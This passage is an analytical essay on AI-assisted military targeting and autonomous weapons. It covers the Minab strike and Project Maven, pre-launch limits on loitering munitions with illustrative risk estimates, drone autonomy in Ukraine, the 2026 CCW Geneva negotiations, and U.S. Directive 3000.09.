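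The UN mission went further and found that the school was the intended point of impact. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes its conclusion that the United States "acted wilfully, that is with the requisite mental element of recklessness", and that the failure to identify the school went "beyond mere negligence". The mission used the broader standard of wilfulness that judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal had accepted, which includes recklessness, so its conclusion doesn't mean that anyone knew children were inside. A court that required intent in the narrow sense might acquit everyone involved. The White House and the State Department rejected the report, which is not legally binding.

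### The case for better tools

Defenders of these systems, by contrast, see Minab as a case for more automation. Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because it can take in far more information than the analysts could. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. Software could have searched those listings and compared satellite images for every site on the target list, which few staffs have enough people to do.

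Central Command seems to agree. The Yeshiva World reports that since the strike, it has worked with Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office on dozens of changes to the system. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use. The targeting process also includes more public information. But Maven cannot correct the official databases, so a person still has to act on its warning. That warning could have no effect, like an analyst's in 2019, if nobody has to respond to it before the strike.

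Suppose that, in the illustrative example, such a software check catches 80 of the 100 errors on the long list before a hurried reviewer sees it, and the reviewer then catches 2 of the remaining 20. That leaves 18 wrongful approvals instead of 90. About 2 percent of the approved targets are now wrong, compared with 7.2 percent on the short list, but the long list still leads to 18 wrongful strikes and the short list to 7. Defenders can truthfully say that each strike has become safer for civilians, while critics can truthfully say that more civilians are dying by mistake. Which comparison matters depends on whether the army needed to attack the extra 800 or so places at all, however accurate the software is.

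ARI, an American AI policy group, accepts that software can find objects in drone footage much faster than analysts and reduce their errors. But it warns that the software can fail without warning in unfamiliar surroundings, so a model trained on overhead images of Houston may do badly in Germany or Russia. In a policy paper of April 2026, ARI asks Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous system attacks, with exceptions for urgent defence. Five seconds might stop an operator from approving by reflex, but it would be far too short to check a recommended building, and it is a quarter of the time that Lavender's approvers reportedly had.

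Requiring reviewers to check specific evidence would be a better safeguard than requiring them to spend a minimum time on each target. Maven could show the date of the latest image beside every recommendation and withhold any building that nobody had checked against a recent image. Reviewers would then take as long as that check needs. This would slow an army down, though perhaps less than it seems, because software has already cut the time it takes to prepare a target list from hours to minutes. Commanders can use the hours they save to examine the same number of targets more carefully, or to attack more of them. Jack Shanahan, the first director of Project Maven, warned after Minab of "short-circuiting critical human review". An army that always uses the saved time to attack more targets will short-circuit that review even if its software keeps getting better.

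## Setting limits in advance on weapons that select their own targets

An officer who launches an autonomous weapon can't look at the target first, as an officer approving a recommended target can, because the weapon has not yet found one. Unless somebody can call the weapon back, the officer's control over the strike comes entirely from limits set before launch.

Suppose an army wants to destroy the tracked, self-propelled howitzers that have been shelling a town. It has loitering munitions, which are small aircraft that circle an area until their software recognises a target and then dive into it. The crew can limit what the munitions attack, where, for how long and how often, and can arrange a way to switch them off.

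The target profile is the set of sensor conditions under which the weapon attacks, here perhaps a tracked hull, a long barrel and a hot engine. A looser profile matches more guns, but also more farm machinery. Some profiles are safer because few civilian objects match them. The Israeli Harpy, for example, homes in on the emissions of air-defence radars. But its profile doesn't cover the radar's surroundings, so a radar beside a block of flats matches as well as one in an empty field.

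The crew chooses an area it knows something about, and a duration short enough that what it knows stays roughly true. The boundary works only if the weapon can determine its position, which an enemy can prevent by jamming satellite navigation. A cap on the number of strikes matters most for a drone with several missiles, or for a swarm, because the system needs a person's permission to continue after reaching the cap. Deactivating a weapon usually requires a radio link, which the enemy may also jam, so designers can add a timer that makes the weapon disarm or destroy itself.

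Limits on what a weapon may target and how long it may operate depend on each other. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) distinguishes objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, from objects that are military only because of their use, purpose or location. A bus carrying soldiers may be carrying schoolchildren a few hours later. An extra half-hour in the air could therefore change whether the bus is a lawful target, but is unlikely to change whether a howitzer is.

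### Whether the person who launches the weapon has chosen the target

An officer launches a munition to attack any self-propelled gun in a block of woodland for the next 30 minutes. Twenty minutes later, it destroys a gun that was ten kilometres away at launch. The officer chose the kind of target, the place and the time, but did not know that this gun existed.

Whether setting limits in advance counts as choosing the target matters legally, because attackers must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argues that nobody can complete this verification at the moment of activation. Verification has four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, classifying the target under the law, and establishing which person or object the weapon is about to hit. The duty concerns the specific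 person or object under attack, so it continues until someone or something has identified that target.

Sari also rejects the idea that the machine selects the target by itself. In NATO's targeting process, selection means narrowing a pool of candidates through many filters. People apply most of these filters before the weapon applies the last one by matching what its sensors detect to the profile. People and the weapon therefore share the selection, and lawyers should ask who did which part of it.

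By contrast, Sari reads the ICRC as requiring the operator to complete verification before launch. That position leaves legal judgement to humans, but it is hard to see how an operator could verify a gun that nobody has found. If Sari is right and the weapon is out of contact, either the machine completes the check or nobody does. A commander judging proportionality has the same problem, because they cannot weigh the harm around a target without knowing where it will be.

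One possible defence of the officer is that they did everything feasible before launch, which is all the law requires. But the officer also chose the weapon. If the army had another munition that sent back a picture before diving, a further check was feasible. The defence is stronger where matching the profile is nearly enough to show that a target is lawful, as with a missile coming towards a ship in open sea, and much weaker for vehicles on a road that civilians use.

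### A rough estimate

Some arithmetic helps to compare settings before launch. Suppose every civilian vehicle in the area passes the weapon's sensors once, and each has the same chance of matching the profile by mistake. Then:

**expected civilian strikes = (vehicles present + arrivals per hour × hours) × chance of a false match**

Here are two illustrative missions with the same weapon.

| | Farmland beside a road | Woodland track |
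|---|---|---|
| Civilian vehicles present at launch | 10 | 2 |
| Arrivals per hour | 4 | 2 |
| Hours | 2 | 0.5 |
| Chance of a false match | 2% | 2% |
| Vehicles exposed | 18 | 3 |
| Expected civilian strikes | 0.36 | 0.06 |

In a hundred such missions, the army should expect to hit about 36 civilian vehicles in the farmland and 6 on the woodland track. The formula applies to a weapon that can strike more than once. A munition with a single warhead has about a 30 percent chance of hitting a civilian vehicle in the farmland, and less if it might strike a real gun first.

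Changing the location lowers the estimate more than shortening the mission does. Cutting the farmland mission to half an hour lowers it only to 0.24, because the ten vehicles already there are exposed from the start. Moving to the woodland but staying for two hours lowers it to 0.12. Engineers would have to reduce the false-match rate from 2 percent to a third of one percent to lower the estimate from 0.36 to 0.06 through software improvements alone.

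### Where the estimate breaks

The assumption about traffic is the easiest to get wrong. If shelling starts nearby and 40 cars escape along the woodland track during the half-hour, the estimate rises from 0.06 to 0.86, even though the crew has kept to every limit it set. A circling weapon may also scan the same car several times. If each scan has an independent 2 percent chance of error, five scans give an almost 10 percent chance of a false match.

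The errors may not be independent either. An average error rate of 2 percent could mean that the software is wrong about one vehicle in 50 at random, or that it is always wrong about combine harvesters and nearly always right about everything else. At harvest time a field might contain six harvesters. A cap of one strike would prevent at least five deaths, even though it hardly changes the average over the year. This is the best argument for limiting the number of strikes as well as the time.

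The formula also leaves out people standing near a correctly identified gun, and it counts a full bus and an empty van as one vehicle each. A crew with the data could correct for both omissions. Surrender is a different kind of problem, because the weapon can identify its target correctly and still kill people who are surrendering, whom the law protects.

The First Additional Protocol prohibits attacking a person who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or who is too badly wounded to defend themselves, as long as that person commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. If the gun's crew climb out and wave a white shirt, the gun is still a military objective, and its shape and heat have not changed. A person watching a video feed could wait until the crew had walked away, but a munition whose software detects only tracks and a barrel would dive at once.

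Soldiers have been able to surrender to drones only because people were watching through them. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi troops on Faylaka Island waved white cloths at an unarmed American drone that was directing a battleship's guns. In May 2023, a Russian soldier in a trench near Bakhmut gestured to a Ukrainian drone that had been attacking him. Its operators understood that he wanted to surrender, dropped a note telling him to follow the drone, and led him to their lines.

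Engineers could train software to recognise a white flag or raised hands. They would then have to decide how it should respond to an enemy who ties a white sheet to every gun. Pretending to surrender in order to kill is a war crime, but a weapon that always holds fire when it detects a white flag is easy to exploit, and one that sometimes fires anyway will kill people who meant to surrender. A human operator faces the same dilemma but has more evidence, such as whether the gun crew have left their weapons behind.

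The ICRC cites surrender as one reason for banning autonomous weapons that target people. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of unlawful attacks on civilians or on wounded and surrendering fighters. Limiting the target profile to vehicles reduces the problem by excluding soldiers on foot, but a vehicle's crew are still in danger while they climb out.

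### What the war in Ukraine has shown

Both sides in Ukraine have used weapons that find their own targets within tight limits. Ukraine has fired German SMArt 155 artillery shells, each of which releases two submunitions over an area. The submunitions search the ground with infrared and radar sensors as they fall. Each one fires at an armoured vehicle if it detects one and destroys itself if it doesn't. The person who fires the gun chooses the area, and the search lasts only as long as the submunitions are falling.

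Russia has scattered POM-3 mines, which detect footsteps with a seismic sensor and throw up a charge that explodes in the air. According to published specifications, the mine self-destructs within a day. That is a strict time limit, but the mine's target profile is very poor because a farmer's footsteps are much like a soldier's.

Drones are harder to classify. Many Ukrainian attack drones now have "last-mile" guidance, in which a pilot marks a target on the screen and software steers the drone for the final stretch, even if jamming cuts the link. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported in March 2025 that this raised the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. The pilot still chooses the target, so these drones are semi-autonomous under the American definition. Bondar described full autonomy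 as a goal Ukraine had not yet reached.

In October 2023 New Scientist reported that the Ukrainian company Saker said its Scout drone had carried out a small number of attacks without human oversight and could recognise 64 types of Russian military object. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, that uses AI to search for and select targets. In the same month Ukraine's security service attacked bombers at several Russian air bases with 117 drones. The service said that some drones lost their signal and used AI to continue along planned routes to designated targets. This attack is close to a model case for limits set in advance, because parked bombers are military by nature and an air base contains few civilians.

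These accounts come from a manufacturer, an enemy's intelligence service and the service that ran the operation, all of which have reasons to exaggerate. A video of a drone hitting a tank does not show whether a pilot or a program picked the tank. Investigators would need the drone's software and logs, which the explosion usually destroys. In March 2026, a Reuters report carried by ThePrint still described the weapons that had raised concern in Ukraine and other wars as "AI-assisted semi-autonomous weapons".

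Humans fully controlled the drones in some of the worst drone attacks on civilians in Ukraine. A UN commission of inquiry concluded in May 2025 that Russian drone operators had committed murder as a crime against humanity by hunting civilians in and around Kherson. The operators could see on live video whom they were attacking. Limits on autonomy would not have protected these victims, because the operators chose the targets themselves and were already breaking existing law.

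The war has also shown a drawback of restricting autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature. Russian assault troops have ridden to the front on motorcycles and in ordinary civilian cars. Under such a restriction, an autonomous weapon could attack a tank but would have to leave these vehicles to human-piloted weapons, even when jamming makes piloting difficult. The restriction may well be worth it, because a target profile that included cars would be far more dangerous to everyone else on the road, but it would put an army under attack at a real disadvantage.

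### The drafts and the adopted report in Geneva

The limits in the howitzer example resemble those that states discussed in Geneva. From 2024 to 2026, the CCW's group of governmental experts (GGE) worked on a "rolling text" of elements for a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised the text after each round. The version of 18 December 2025 (GGE on LAWS, *Rolling text*, 2025) required "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed measures to secure it.

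The chair circulated a draft final report in July 2026. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) describes the main parts of the draft's paragraph on human judgement and control, and urges states to adopt it or something stronger. The group met for the last time from 31 August to 4 September and adopted its report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, by consensus on the final day.

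| Clause | December 2025 draft | July 2026 draft | Final week and adopted report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic requirement | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Human judgement and control, which need not be constant or direct | "Control and human judgment" |
| Body of law | International law, in particular humanitarian law | The same | International law applicable in armed conflict, in the chair's summary |
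| Legal assessment | By a human, with particular regard to how the system identifies, selects and engages | By a human, under a responsible chain of command | Human review of targets identified by AI reportedly deleted |
| Ethics | Due regard for ethical considerations | Kept | Reportedly deleted |
| Target types, duration and area | Named as limits on the operation | Kept | In the chair's proposal during the week |
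| Number of engagements | Named as a limit | Kept | Left out of the chair's proposal; several states asked for it back |
| Military objects only | Included | Removed | The ICRC asked for a stricter version |
| Changes to the mission | The system may not make significant changes without human intervention | Only a human may change targets and mission parameters | Türkiye reads the clause as allowing autonomous functions within limits a person has authorised |
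| Deactivation | Timely deactivation, self-destruction or self-neutralisation | Kept | In the chair's proposal, as something the user must be able to do |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability | Testing so that people understand the system's capabilities and limits | All four required | All four reportedly deleted |

Delegates argued at length over the change from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment" in a session transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Israel welcomed the new order because it thought people were likely to read the old phrase as continuous human control. Pakistan objected that "control" without "human" in front of it could mean that a machine controls itself. Norway thought the new order was acceptable if the rest of the package made clear what human control involved.

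The main disagreement was over human control after launch. The chair had proposed that people may exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determine that the weapon's use will comply with humanitarian law. Norway feared this would mean that a decision before activation was enough, although the law requires attackers to take constant care and to reassess when circumstances change. Norway and Ireland wanted people to remain able to act on their judgement while the system operates. Singapore replied that this was impossible for air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. Israel went further and denied that humanitarian law requires a human determination for each use.

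Pakistan explained that the wording matters because care is a standard of conduct, while capacity is an ability to act. If the text required only care, a commander who planned diligently would satisfy it even if nobody could stop the weapon afterwards. In the woodland example, the crew took care by setting a half-hour limit, but whether it could respond when 40 cars appeared depends on the radio.

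Norway, Nigeria and others also wanted the limit on the number of engagements restored. Norway thought a concrete limit gave more guidance, and the harvest example suggests that Norway is right, though the chair's supporters could answer that "scale of the operation" already covered the number of engagements.

### The last day

The group spent almost 15 hours behind closed doors on revisions on 4 September. According to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), relaying Washington Post reporting, American and Russian diplomats forced the removal of several safeguards: the requirement that weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, the reference to ethical considerations, and a provision for humans to review targets identified by AI before an attack. The Post relied on three people familiar with the talks and on documents it had seen. Neither government responded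 to its questions.

Human Rights Watch separately blamed both countries for weakening the text, and said the final version no longer included explainability, traceability or references to the design and development of weapons. *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the United Nations transcript of the preparatory meeting a week later, supports part of this account. In it, Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations, which Austria did not name, had brought fundamental changes "at last minute" and that negotiators had deleted important paragraphs.

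The deletions vary in importance. Deleting the requirements for predictability and reliability is serious, because a crew that doesn't know the false-match rate cannot make even the rough estimate above. The loss is partial, because the chair's summary still includes a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. Explainability would have been harder to achieve for weapons that rely on neural networks, and testing may protect civilians better than an explanation does. Traceability matters most after a wrongful strike, when investigators need to know what the weapon detected and who set its limits.

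The deleted human review is harder to judge. No clause in the December draft required a person to look at each target an autonomous weapon found, and such a requirement would have made the weapon semi-autonomous. The closest clause called for a human to assess legal obligations regarding the identification, selection and engagement functions. If this is what the negotiators removed, they weakened the duty to think about the weapon's targets in advance but did not remove an agreed veto.

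The report characterises autonomous weapons in much the usual way, but by what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. In a United Nations transcript of the last day, the chair explains the boundary. If military personnel have picked out a particular formation of vehicles, they have selected a "specific group of targets" themselves. If they have named only a class, such as tanks, and the system determines which tanks to attack, the system falls within the characterisation.

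That line is sensible and matches Sari's point about who did which part of the selecting. But Sari argues in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that other parts of the wording are too loose. Earlier drafts covered components "functionally integrated" with a weapon, while the adopted text covers a combination "operating together". In a network where any of a hundred sensors might pass data to any launcher, people may be unable to tell beforehand which combination counts as the weapon. The chair maintained that the two phrases meant the same thing.

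### Türkiye's reading and the Red Cross's additions

Shortly before the report's adoption, Türkiye said it would join the consensus only because the elements created no new legal obligations. It read "must" in the text as restating duties that each state already had. For Türkiye, these exclude duties under the First Additional Protocol, which it has not joined. It did not accept that control and human judgement were new legal standards, or that they required constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use.

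Türkiye also understood the clause on mission changes to allow autonomous functions within parameters that a person had already authorised, "including for self-protection and navigation". Letting a drone navigate around a storm is harmless. Self-protection could mean dodging a missile, but it could also mean firing at whoever launched it, which a crew that had authorised attacks on howitzers might not expect. Other states need not share this reading, but it shows how little a government has to change to accept the report.

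The ICRC wanted to move in the opposite direction. It regarded the July draft as a sufficient basis for negotiations but proposed two additions:

- a ban on developing or using autonomous weapons that the presence, proximity or contact of a person triggers, or whose target profile otherwise represents people
- a restriction of all other autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature

The ban's wording comes from the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines. It would cover the POM-3 and an armed sentry that fires at anyone who approaches. It would not protect the crew inside a howitzer, because the target profile represents a vehicle. The December draft had limited these weapons to "military objects", and the ICRC wanted to restore that restriction in clearer terms.

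The ICRC's reasons for the ban go beyond surrender. Armed groups and criminals might acquire such weapons, and so might police forces, although human rights law permits force only when absolutely necessary. Some supporters of a ban would add that killing people by machine offends their dignity. The practical reasons are enough to make the proposal attractive, because software is better at recognising a howitzer than at telling whether a man with a rifle is still fighting.

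### The review conference in November

By early September, more than 70 states supported the group's work as a basis for negotiations, up from 42 a year earlier, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Human Rights Watch was disappointed with the adopted report, but its *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) still called the text a sufficient foundation for a treaty.

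The CCW's 128 member states met in November to decide the next step. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol, and campaigners counted 98 states that supported negotiating one or were open to it. That was not enough under the consensus rule. Jurist reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms and that Russia raised procedural objections.

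The compromise of 21 November gives the expert group two more years to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate negotiating mandate. Both reactions are understandable, since the group can now draft provisions but any large military power can still prevent them from becoming law.

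Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW, as states did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 after failing to get strong enough rules within it. Russia told the preparatory meeting that using another forum would be counterproductive. If the countries that build most of these weapons did not join, the treaty would not bind them, though it might make the weapons harder to sell or to use alongside allies.

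### The American directive

U.S. Directive 3000.09 already contains limits much like those in the Geneva drafts, in addition to its general standard of appropriate human judgment. An autonomous weapon must complete its attacks within a timeframe and geographic area consistent with the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must stop or seek further input from an operator. The controls must give trained operators clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and testers must check that the weapon works as anticipated in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts.

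Senior officials review a weapon twice, before development and again before the armed forces field it. Some defensive systems are exempt, including supervised ones that protect bases and ships from sudden or massed attacks. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the reviews for urgent military need.

The directive does not ban weapons that target people or restrict other weapons to objects that are military by nature. It does require the armed forces to follow the Pentagon's principles for AI, which include reliability and traceability. If the Post and Human Rights Watch are right, American diplomats removed some of the Pentagon's own standards from the Geneva report. They may have objected less to the standards than to letting foreign governments interpret them or making them harder to change.

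President Trump ordered an update of the directive in June 2026, but the Pentagon had not released a new version by late September. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the directive's definitions because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The revision could clarify the current limits on time and area, or remove them. The government can do either without asking Congress or any other country, which is the main weakness of a national policy as a safeguard.

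### Whether existing law is enough

Russia, Israel and Türkiye each defended existing law in Geneva. Put together, their case runs roughly as follows:

1. Humanitarian law applies to every weapon, whatever technology it uses.
2. It already forbids indiscriminate attacks and requires attackers to verify targets and take precautions.
3. What those duties require depends on the circumstances, so a fixed list of measures would forbid some lawful and useful attacks.
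4. States should therefore apply the law they have and choose their own methods of control.

Russia also said that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. The third premise is somewhat persuasive, because a half-hour limit that makes sense over a village would be pointless for a system guarding a ship, and requiring approval for every shot would get the crew killed.

Those who want new law mostly accept the first two premises. In the September debate, the Red Cross delegation agreed that control over a weapon's effects follows from existing rules. It argued for a treaty because those rules leave too much open, and the debate is good evidence for this. Norway thinks the law may require reassessment after launch, while Israel thinks measures taken before use can be enough. Sari and the ICRC disagree about whether anyone can complete verification at activation. If governments and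 specialists interpret the same duty so differently, commanders in different armies will get different answers about what the law requires before they launch a munition that will operate for half an hour.

A treaty modelled on the July draft would settle only part of this. The Red Cross delegation defended the draft by pointing out that it set no maximum area or duration. That made the measures easier to accept, but two armies could both comply while one let a weapon operate over farmland for 20 minutes and the other for six hours. The bans the ICRC proposed would add more to existing law than the general clauses on control, because a commander can judge much more easily whether a target profile represents people than whether control is sufficient.

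Supporters also hope that a treaty would clarify who is responsible for a wrongful strike. Command responsibility does not easily cover crimes that no subordinate committed, and the Geneva texts mostly restate that states and individuals remain responsible. Responsibility would be clearer if a treaty required armies to record the target profile, area, duration and strike limit for every launch, and the name of the person who set them.

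Even clear bans can fail under pressure. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all of which border Russia, gave notice that they were leaving the treaty against anti-personnel mines. A ban on autonomous weapons would also be harder to check than a ban on mines. An inspector can recognise a mine, but a drone that needs a pilot to choose its targets could start choosing them itself after a software update. Inspectors would have to rely on launch records and the software's own logs, so negotiators have good reason to put traceability back into the text in 2027.
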